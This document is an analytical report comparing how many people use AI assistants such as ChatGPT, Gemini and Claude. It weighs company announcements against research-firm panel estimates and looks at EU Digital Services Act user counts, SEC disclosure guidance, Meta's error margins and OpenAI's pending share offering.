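Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, publishes no total user count. It took a step towards wider disclosure by filing its own S-1 on 1 June 2026, but the filing was confidential, as Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*. The SEC reviews a confidential filing before investors can read it. More than four months later, The News in Data still found no user count from the company and relied on research firms' estimates.

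Anthropic talks mainly about revenue and business customers. About 80 per cent of its business comes from enterprise clients, and Claude is not widely used by consumers, according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*. A user count would therefore put Anthropic far behind OpenAI and miss much of what it sells, because a programmer who runs Claude all day counts the same as someone who sends one free message a week. That omission is a good reason to prefer other measures, though they also favour a company with fewer users.

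The number of business customers doesn't show how many people use Claude. One customer may be a design studio with three employees, a bank with 100,000, or a company whose own app brings Claude to millions. Microsoft, among other companies, sells access to Anthropic's models through Foundry, its platform for building AI software. Someone who uses Claude in a Microsoft product could be included in Microsoft's total, but Anthropic publishes no count that would include them.

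### Setting the figures against ChatGPT's

Each of the four companies leaves out different information. Comparing a company's figure with the one OpenAI announced for ChatGPT at about the same time avoids the problem of mismatched dates, but the other problems remain.

| Assistant | Monthly users | Date | ChatGPT's weekly users | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 1 billion | May 2025 | Between 500 and 700 million | No newer total, no definition of use |
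| Copilot family | More than 150 million | October 2025 | 800 million | Mixture of products |
| Grok | 117 million | March 2026 | More than 900 million | Unstated qualifying action on X |
| Claude | Not published | – | – | No figure |

Comparing ChatGPT's weekly users with Copilot's and Grok's monthly users can only understate ChatGPT's lead, so it does not affect the order. ChatGPT had at least five times as many monthly users as the Copilot family, if Copilot's total was close to 150 million, and more than seven times as many as Grok. Only an extremely large difference in how the companies define an active user could reverse either result.

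It is less certain whether ChatGPT or Meta AI had more weekly users in May 2025. Assuming ChatGPT had 600 million, Meta AI had fewer if its billion monthly users were more than 1.67 times its weekly users. That ratio is probably high for an assistant that people come across while doing something else, so ChatGPT was probably already ahead on weekly users when Zuckerberg announced the billion monthly users.

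## What research firms estimate

Research firms such as Sensor Tower, Similarweb and Apptopia estimate how many people use each chatbot, mostly by tracking what a sample of people do on their phones and computers. Each firm can apply the same definition to every chatbot. But Daring Fireball's *What's the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023) points out that Sensor Tower has neither the app stores' records nor the app makers' data, so it can only estimate use.

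### How the estimates work

Sensor Tower publishes its own apps, and people who install them agree to share data about what they do on their devices, according to the firm's *Responsibly Sourced Data*. The Information reports that the firm says it tracks five million consumers worldwide. A firm makes a panel estimate by scaling up such a sample to the whole population. For example, if a country has 100 million phones and 40,000 of the 200,000 panellists there open ChatGPT in May, the estimate is 20 million monthly users.

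A panel this large has very little random error. If a tenth of five million panellists use an app, chance would rarely shift an estimate of its users among five billion people by more than about 1.3 million. Bias is a much bigger risk. People who install a free app and agree to share their data may differ from everyone else, and a bigger panel doesn't correct that. If panellists are 25% more likely than other people to use a chatbot, the estimate is 25% too high. Firms try to correct for this with statistical models. The *Data Usage Policy* of data.ai, now part of Sensor Tower, describes the company's product as a proprietary statistical model and "not a survey or study".

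Research firms also use app stores' charts of the most popular apps. A firm that knows the actual downloads of some apps can estimate the rest from their ranks. But downloads measure new installations, so they exclude someone who installed ChatGPT two years ago and uses it every day, as well as any assistant that comes with the phone.

For websites, firms estimate both visits and visitors. In Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* (2026), a visit ends after 30 minutes without activity, so someone who asks ChatGPT a question at nine, noon and four makes three visits but is one unique visitor. Sensor Tower's "True Audience" is meant to count each person once, even if they use the app, the mobile website and the desktop website. This is hard because a firm that has data from someone's phone doesn't necessarily have data from their laptop.

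Most of this data is incomplete for China. Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026* estimates Android downloads only from Google Play, but Android users in China get their apps from other stores. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, an analysis by the consultancy Kepios, leaves China out of its Similarweb figures for lack of data. These omissions hardly affect the figures for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which aren't officially available in mainland China, but they make DeepSeek's figures much too low.

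Panels can detect people who use a chatbot without an account, whom a company might leave out of its own count, but they miss people who use a model through another company's software.

### Two numbers for ChatGPT

According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), published on 16 June, ChatGPT's mobile app reached one billion monthly active users in May. Drawing on the same research, Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives a different total for ChatGPT, more than 1.1 billion, along with 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude.

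Shah (2026) notes in *ChatGPT becomes fastest app in history to reach 1 billion monthly users* that the billion covers only the app. The 1.1 billion almost certainly adds people who use only the website. Tech Newsday puts Gemini's market share at 27.7 per cent and Claude's at 10.3 per cent. Dividing each chatbot's user total by its share gives a market of about 2.39 billion, and ChatGPT's 46.4 per cent of that is 1.11 billion. Sensor Tower bases ChatGPT's share on True Audience, so the user totals for all three chatbots must be True Audience figures too.

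The 2.39 billion is probably the sum of each assistant's users, with people who use two assistants counted twice. If so, ChatGPT's 46 per cent share understates the proportion of AI users who use it. DataReportal found that in August 2025 about four in five users of the leading assistants outside China used ChatGPT at least once a month.

| Assistant | App only | App and website | Company's own figure |
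|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1 billion | 1.1 billion | More than 900 million a week (March) |
| Gemini | – | 662 million | More than 900 million a month (May) |
| Claude | 56 million | 245 million | None |

If both ChatGPT estimates are right, only about one user in ten uses the website and never the app. That is surprisingly few, because the website's audience was nearly as large as the app's in August 2025, when Similarweb estimated 489 million monthly website visitors and 557 million app users, according to DataReportal. Many people may have moved to the app since then, and Similarweb counts "device identities", so one person with two browsers may count twice. Sensor Tower's web data also cover only 56 markets. If True Audience leaves out app users in other countries too, the 1.1 billion isn't a worldwide total, and the share of users who use only the website is higher than one in ten.

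The difference between the two measures has already caused confusion. In late 2025 The Information reported Sensor Tower's estimate that ChatGPT had 810 million monthly users in November, under a headline that put its *weekly* users at nearly 900 million. The 810 million was probably an app figure. Reuters (2026) gives Sensor Tower's growth rate for ChatGPT as 62 per cent a year, which puts the app at about 617 million users in May 2025 and a billion a year later. The estimate for November, midway through that year, is almost exactly halfway between the two figures.

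Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, later compared the 810 million with Google's count of 750 million for Gemini and concluded that the gap was narrowing rapidly. Gemini was growing fast, but the 810 million is an outside estimate that probably excludes the website, while the 750 million is a company's count of its own product. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced more than 900 million weekly users, so ChatGPT's lead was much larger by the companies' own counts.

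### The gap for Gemini

Sensor Tower's estimate for Gemini in May is 662 million users, which is 238 million (26 per cent) fewer than the 900 million Google announced that month. Timing can't explain the gap, because Google announced its figure on 19 May, before the month ended, and Gemini was growing. An estimate for the whole of May should therefore have been slightly higher than Google's count.

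Part of the gap could arise because Sensor Tower tries to count individuals, while Google may count accounts. If one person in ten used Gemini through both a private and a work account, a count of accounts would be 66 million higher than Sensor Tower's figure. Geography could explain a similar amount. If True Audience covers only 56 markets and a tenth of Gemini's users live elsewhere, the worldwide estimate would be about 736 million. Both adjustments together would raise it to about 809 million, closing more than half the gap. The actual fractions are unknown, but one in ten is not an extreme assumption for either.

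The assistant built into Android is another likely cause, because a panel may record someone who starts it by voice as a user of the Google app, which hosts it. More than three billion Android devices are in use. If the owners of about one in 13 used Gemini only this way, that would account for the whole gap. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) gives a similar warning about its data, which cover only mobile apps. It ranks Meta AI's app above Gemini's by daily users in the United States, but says this doesn't mean Meta AI has more users overall.

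Older estimates suggest that Gemini is unusually hard to measure. Similarweb estimated that Gemini had 70 million app users and 122 million website visitors in August 2025, or at most 192 million people, whereas Google had reported more than 450 million in July. Similarweb doesn't seem to undercount chatbots in general, because its two figures for ChatGPT add up to 1.05 billion, well above the roughly 700 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in August.

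The research firms also disagree about Gemini. The Information reported that Sensor Tower's monthly count for Gemini rose by roughly 30 per cent between August and November 2025, to 346 million, so the August count was about 266 million. If that is an app figure, it is nearly four times Similarweb's 70 million for the same month. The equivalent ratio for ChatGPT's app is only about 1.4. Perhaps Sensor Tower counts some use of Gemini's built-in Android features and Similarweb doesn't. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) attributes Gemini's growth partly to "strong Android integration", which suggests that Sensor Tower counts at least some of that use.

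Gemini in Chrome is a limited explanation, because in May it had not yet reached Android phones and could have added people only on computers and other devices.

Both figures may well be roughly right but measure different things. Google's could include everyone who triggered Gemini on any device, while Sensor Tower's could be closer to the number of people who opened the app or the website. Comparing only iPhone users would help test this, because Gemini isn't the iPhone's built-in assistant. Google reported more than 100 million iPhone users in August 2026. If Sensor Tower's iPhone estimate for that month were close to Google's, Android would be the likely source of the gap. If it were also a quarter lower, the cause would have to be something that affects both kinds of phone, such as duplicate accounts or a biased panel.

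### Claude

There is no company figure for Claude to check the estimates against. Sensor Tower's estimate of 245 million users for May includes the website. According to Reuters, the firm estimated that Claude's app had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter. Together, these estimates imply that more than three quarters of Claude's users use only the website, compared with about a tenth of ChatGPT's. Some difference is unsurprising, because many people use Claude for programming and office work at a computer. A ranking of phone apps therefore makes Claude look much smaller than it is.

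The News in Data reports that Similarweb's estimate of the app's monthly users rose from 9 million in August 2025 to 157 million in August 2026. The later figure is nearly three times Sensor Tower's estimate for the second quarter, although the two are only a few months apart.

A difference in method is a more likely explanation than rapid growth over the summer. According to Apptopia, the number of people using Claude's app each day in the United States, one of its main markets, peaked in June and was 12.4 per cent lower by August. Growth elsewhere might have made up for this, but the app's user numbers worldwide would have had to almost triple.

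The two firms' estimates seem to have been similar a year earlier. Sensor Tower's growth rate of about 640 per cent implies roughly 7.6 million app users in the second quarter of 2025, close to Similarweb's 9 million that August. The estimates diverged as Claude grew, so at least one firm must have measured that growth badly. Without a figure from Anthropic, outsiders can't tell which.

Even the total of 245 million may leave out some of Claude's heaviest users, because a programmer who runs Claude from a command line may never open the app or the website. The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds* (2026) notes that Sensor Tower's revenue estimates are also incomplete, since they cover phone apps but not the business contracts that bring in most of Anthropic's income.

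### From weekly to monthly users of ChatGPT

Estimating ChatGPT's monthly users from OpenAI's weekly figures requires a monthly-to-weekly ratio, which lies between 1 and about 4 when use is steady. The ratio also gives the average number of weeks in which each monthly user comes back:

average active weeks out of four = 4 ÷ monthly-to-weekly ratio

The table applies this to three suggested ratios. The last column shows the share of monthly users who would come every week if the rest came only once in four weeks.

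| Basis | Ratio | Monthly users for 1 billion weekly | Average active weeks out of four | Share who come every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower's 1.1 billion and OpenAI's 900 million | 1.2 | 1.2 billion | 3.3 | 78% |
| DataReportal, August 2025 | 1.3 | 1.3 billion | 3.1 | 69% |
| Mobile Dev Memo's hypothetical | 2 | 2 billion | 2 | 33% |

DataReportal's ratio of monthly to weekly users, which Kepios calculated from Similarweb data, is the best documented. Its main strength is that both counts come from the same source, so the ratio doesn't change if Similarweb misses the same share of ChatGPT's users in each. It would be too low if the missing people were mostly occasional users. It would be too high if Similarweb often counted one person as two, because people have more time in a month than in a week to switch browsers or clear their cookies. August may also be unusual, since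 DataReportal notes that use of AI tools falls during school holidays in the northern hemisphere.

A rough check gives a similar result. Similarweb's app and website figures for that month add up to 1.046 billion, but some people used both. Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* puts this group at 12.6 per cent of AI assistant users in the United States in late 2025. If the same share applied to ChatGPT worldwide, it had

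1.046 billion ÷ 1.126 ≈ 929 million

monthly users. OpenAI's weekly count was then between about 700 and 750 million, so the ratio was between 1.24 and 1.33. This calculation combines three sources and applies an American percentage to the whole world, so the close agreement with 1.3 is partly luck.

The ratio of 1.2 in the table is rougher, because it divides Sensor Tower's estimate by OpenAI's own count, which has a different method and date. OpenAI's figure of more than 900 million dates from February and March. By May the true number was probably nearer 950 million, which lowers the ratio to about 1.17, or to 1.05 if only the app's one billion users are counted. The same method gives an impossible ratio below 1 for November 2025, when Sensor Tower's estimate of 810 million monthly users was probably lower than OpenAI's number of weekly users.

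Sensor Tower may also undercount ChatGPT. If it missed the same share of ChatGPT's users as it appears to miss of Gemini's, ChatGPT would have had about 1.5 billion monthly users in May and a ratio of 1.6. Those figures are probably too high, because much of the gap for Gemini may come from Android's built-in assistant, and ChatGPT has no equivalent on that scale.

*State of Consumer AI 2025*, a review by the venture capital firm a16z, cites the research company Yipit's finding that ChatGPT's daily users were 36 per cent of its monthly users. The average monthly user was therefore active on about 11 days out of 30. This makes it look unlikely that nearly one billion weekly users correspond to two billion or more monthly users, as Eric Seufert suggested they might in Mobile Dev Memo.

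The ratio is highest, for a given number of active days, when people split into those who come every day and those who come only once. To produce Yipit's average, 34 per cent of users would have to come every day and 66 per cent once a month. In an average week, ChatGPT would see all the daily users and 7/30 of the others:

0.34 + 0.66 × 7/30 ≈ 0.49

This gives a ratio of about 2. Any less extreme pattern gives a lower ratio, and if everyone had the same 36 per cent chance of using ChatGPT on any given day, it would be only 1.05. Two billion is therefore close to the maximum consistent with Yipit's figure, unless the people it tracks use ChatGPT more often than the rest of the world. For Gemini, Yipit's figure was 21 per cent, or about six days a month, which allows a ratio of up to 2.7, so ChatGPT's ratio shouldn't be applied to Gemini.

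More recent evidence on frequency is indirect. Huang puts ChatGPT use at about 215 minutes per user per month in the first half of 2026, and Apptopia reports in its August brief that Americans spend about 22 minutes a day in the app. Dividing the monthly figure by the daily one gives roughly ten active days a month, close to Yipit's eleven, though the figures come from different firms and may cover different countries. At ten days, the highest possible ratio is about 2.1.

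It is unclear whether the ratio has changed since August 2025. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that people use ChatGPT more often over time, which would tend to lower the ratio. But a growing product also gains new users, who may use it less often. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that the app's daily users had fallen worldwide for three months in a row by February, while Sensor Tower's monthly total was rising. If both are right, the average user was opening the app less often. Friar said in January that daily use was reaching record highs, which contradicts Apptopia's finding unless growth on the website outweighed the decline in the app.

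A reasonable central estimate for the ratio of monthly to weekly users is therefore 1.3, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 1.6. At 1.3, the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI announced in September 2026 correspond to about 1.56 billion monthly users, and the range gives 1.44 to 1.92 billion.

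## User counts that the law defines

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, specifies what a company must count and over what period. Under American securities rules, a company can choose its own measure of users but is expected to explain it to investors. OpenAI already publishes a count under the DSA for one part of ChatGPT. The American rules will apply to OpenAI if it sells shares to the public.

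### The EU's counting rule

Search engines and online platforms must publish their average number of monthly active recipients in the EU at least once every six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. A service with 45 million or more, about a tenth of the EU's population, can be designated "very large", which brings stricter duties.

In the Act, a "recipient" is a user. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe* defines active recipients in general as users who actively view or interact with the platform. For search engines, Article 3 of the Act more specifically defines an active recipient as someone who has submitted a query and seen information that the search engine presents in response. Recital 77, an explanatory passage, adds that people count whether or not they have registered. Someone who uses both the website and the app should count only once, where possible.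 Companies may leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking.

The Act therefore settles the period and the qualifying action, and goes some way towards settling the unit. The published figure is the mean of six monthly counts:

average = (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄ + M₅ + M₆) ÷ 6

Someone who uses the service in only one of the six months adds one user to that month's count and a sixth of a user to the average. The published figure is therefore lower than the number of different people who used the service during the half-year, unless all of them used it every month.

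### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT search

OpenAI reports under this rule for "ChatGPT search", which it describes as its online search features, and not for ChatGPT as a whole.

| Six months to | Average monthly recipients in the EU | Change from the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | – |
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 3.7 times |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.9 times |
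| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | Up 32% |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | Up 17% |

The latest figure comes from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, which no longer shows the earlier figures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* took the first figure from an archived screenshot. Search Engine Land and Travel Tomorrow quote OpenAI's wording for the second and third, and Search Engine Journal reports the fourth.

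The first figure, 11.2 million, is hard to compare with the rest. OpenAI launched ChatGPT search on 31 October 2024, the last day of the period it covers, so most of those users must have used earlier features that let ChatGPT browse the web. The first two periods also overlap, because the second began on 1 October.

When a product is growing fast, a six-month average lags behind its current user count. The figure of 41.3 million was just below the threshold of 45 million, but a straight line between the midpoints of the second and third periods suggests that the monthly count passed the threshold in January 2025. The published average didn't pass it until October 2025.

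The European Commission, which enforces the strictest part of the Act, then had to decide whether a chatbot could count as a search engine. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was assessing OpenAI's numbers and that large language models needed analysis "on a case-by-case basis", according to GDN Online. It was still assessing them in April, when *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the fourth figure.

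On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", about ten months after OpenAI first published a figure above the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The law firm Slaughter and May counts 28 very large platforms and search engines, including the three new ones.

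The Commission based the designation on the number OpenAI had declared, though the Act lets it ask a company to explain and substantiate its calculation. Very large services must also undergo independent audits of their compliance, which should include the duty to publish user numbers. The EU figure may therefore become the first of OpenAI's user counts that an outside auditor has to examine.

### Why the EU figure can't give a world total

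The count covers only people who use search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call them "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU, because the chatbot can answer many questions without searching the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" for this reason. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. This definition fits ChatGPT's search function much better than it fits a conversation about a cover letter.

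According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the designation names ChatGPT and doesn't appear to separate its functions. They contrast it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. After the designation, OpenAI published a figure for the six months to September that still covers only search.

The share of ChatGPT's EU users included in the search count is unknown and has probably grown. Between the midpoints of the first and last periods, the EU search count rose almost 17-fold, while ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide rose roughly fivefold. ChatGPT may have grown faster in the EU than elsewhere, but much of the difference must come from a larger share of users getting answers based on a web search. ChatGPT can search the web without being asked, so OpenAI could raise the count by making it search more often, much as Google could raise its count for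 AI Overviews by showing more of them.

Europeans also aren't typical of the world. The latest figure is equal to about 41 per cent of the EU's 450 million people. The same share of the world's 8.2 billion would be 3.4 billion monthly users, far above any reasonable estimate for ChatGPT. A proper conversion would need two fractions that OpenAI doesn't publish:

world total = EU search users ÷ (share of EU users who search × EU share of all users)

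If 90 per cent of ChatGPT's EU users get a search-based answer in a given month, and the EU has 18 per cent of all ChatGPT users, the world total is about 1.15 billion. If those shares are 70 and 12 per cent, the total is 2.2 billion. Both pairs of assumptions are plausible, and the range between these totals is wider than the one derived from OpenAI's weekly figures and the monthly-to-weekly ratio.

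The average for ChatGPT search gives a minimum for ChatGPT as a whole, because everyone who uses ChatGPT search uses ChatGPT. Assuming OpenAI counted few people twice, ChatGPT had an average of at least 185.6 million monthly users in the EU between April and September 2026. OpenAI warns that nobody should use the average for anything except complying with the Act, but that warning is too broad because the average can be used to establish this minimum.

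### What American securities rules expect

The SEC's guidance on performance measures, which took effect on 25 February 2020, lists daily and monthly active users among its examples. It applies to the part of a company's filings where managers discuss results (Federal Register, 2020). The SEC generally expects a company to define the measure, explain how it is calculated, and say why it is useful and how managers use it to run the business. The company should also consider whether investors need to know about any estimates or assumptions behind the number.

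Under the guidance, a company that changes how it calculates a measure should also consider disclosing what changed, why, and how much the change affected the figures. If the effect is large, it may need to recalculate earlier figures so that readers can compare them. Suppose a company reports 900 million users of its chatbot, then adds a coding tool to the count and reports 930 million. Without an explanation, investors would see growth of 30 million where there might have been none. OpenAI gave no such explanation when it changed its wording after July, for example from "models" to "products".

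The measures in a filing also shouldn't differ materially from those managers use to make decisions, according to a footnote in the Federal Register. If OpenAI's managers mainly watch the daily user count, for example, investors could fairly ask why a filing gave only the weekly one.

The SEC asks companies to "consider" many of these disclosures, and only where the information is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor's decision. A filing may also lack a full definition. SpaceX's gave a figure for Grok without explaining what counts as using Grok inside X.

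### Meta's estimate of people

Meta shows how much a company can disclose under these rules. Its *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report for 2024, has a section near the front called "Limitations of Key Metrics and Other Data", and its quarterly reports include it too. Meta's main measure is daily active people, which is meant to count each person once across its four apps.

Meta develops its account-matching models from internal reviews of limited samples of accounts, and the models' errors can raise or lower the user count. A woman with Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp accounts should count once, but she counts twice if the models fail to connect her WhatsApp account to the other two. If they wrongly join her Facebook account to that of a brother who uses the same tablet, two people count as one. These errors partly cancel out in the total, but not necessarily completely.

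Meta estimates an error margin of about 3 per cent for its count of daily active people. Meta (2026) reports an average of 3.60 billion for June 2026, so the margin is about 108 million either way. The count had grown by 3 per cent in a year, which is no more than the margin. The growth may still be real, because a similar error in both years would hardly change the growth rate, but Meta warns that its figures may show trends that don't match actual changes in use.

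Meta calibrates its models against user surveys about monthly use, but the measure it publishes is daily. Meta also says it generally won't correct an old figure if the mistake is within the error margin, so small errors can stay in the published series.

Meta gives no separate percentage for duplicate accounts in these reports. The matching is supposed to remove them, and the error margin is meant to allow for matching errors. Meta does estimate false accounts separately. For the last quarter of 2024, it estimated that less than 3 per cent of its daily active people consisted solely of "violating" accounts, such as bots and spam. A year later the estimate was less than 5 per cent.

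Meta attributes the increase to a new method that uses better signals and focuses on an account's most recent activity. The old method left a person out of the estimate if they had any legitimate account, while the new one does so only if that account is active. Someone who posts spam every day but also has a genuine account they abandoned years ago could therefore be left out under the old method but counted under the new one. Meta (2026) reports 3.58 billion daily active people in December 2025, which puts the upper limit at 179 million under the new estimate. It would have been 107 million if the limit had stayed at 3 per cent.

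Meta roughly follows the SEC's guidance here by explaining what changed, why, and in which direction the estimate moved. But it doesn't give the 2025 estimate under the old method, so readers can't check whether the number of violating accounts also rose. It also discloses nothing comparable for Meta AI, whose billion monthly users still have no published definition.

OpenAI has published neither an error margin nor an estimate of false accounts. If Meta's percentages applied to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the margin would be 36 million either way and fewer than 60 million accounts would be false. ChatGPT's actual percentages could be much higher, because Meta has spent years matching accounts and people on ChatGPT's free plan have a reason to open a second account when they reach a usage limit.

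### OpenAI's confidential filing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible share offering. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Altman ruled out an offering that year, saying that concerns about AI safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". On 4 November, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). The latest report, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 1 December 2026), puts the listing in the first half of 2027.

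As of early December, OpenAI had published no securities filing that defined its active users. That could change some weeks before a listing, because American rules require a company to make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The process can be fairly quick. Anthropic, which also filed confidentially in June, had completed its offering by 20 November, according to EconoTimes.

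The July statement left several questions open, and a filing like Meta's would answer most of them in a few lines.

| Question | Lines that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Was the billion weekly or monthly? | The name and definition of the user measure |
| What does a user have to do? | The same definition, if it names an action such as sending a message |
| Does it include Codex, or people who reach the models through other companies' apps? | A list of the products and access routes included |
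| Does it count people or accounts? | The section on the measure's limitations, with any error margin and estimate of false accounts |
| Is it a peak, a snapshot or an average? | The heading of the table of quarterly figures |
| Did the definition change in 2026? | A note on changes in method, with recalculated earlier figures |

Even these lines might not show whether ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users on 31 July. If OpenAI reported quarterly averages, the July count would be averaged with those for August and September. Figures for the last week of each quarter would be more useful, because they would show how close ChatGPT was to a billion at the end of June and how far past it was three months later.

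OpenAI might also give user counts a small place in the filing. In an April interview reported by Fortune (2026), Friar said the company was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", but the example was how it measures revenue. According to Kitson, Brockman said in November that most of OpenAI's revenue now comes from business customers, so the company could emphasise contracts and paid seats. Leaving out weekly users altogether would be harder to justify, because OpenAI has cited them in one funding announcement after another and now sells advertising, which depends on how many people use ChatGPT.
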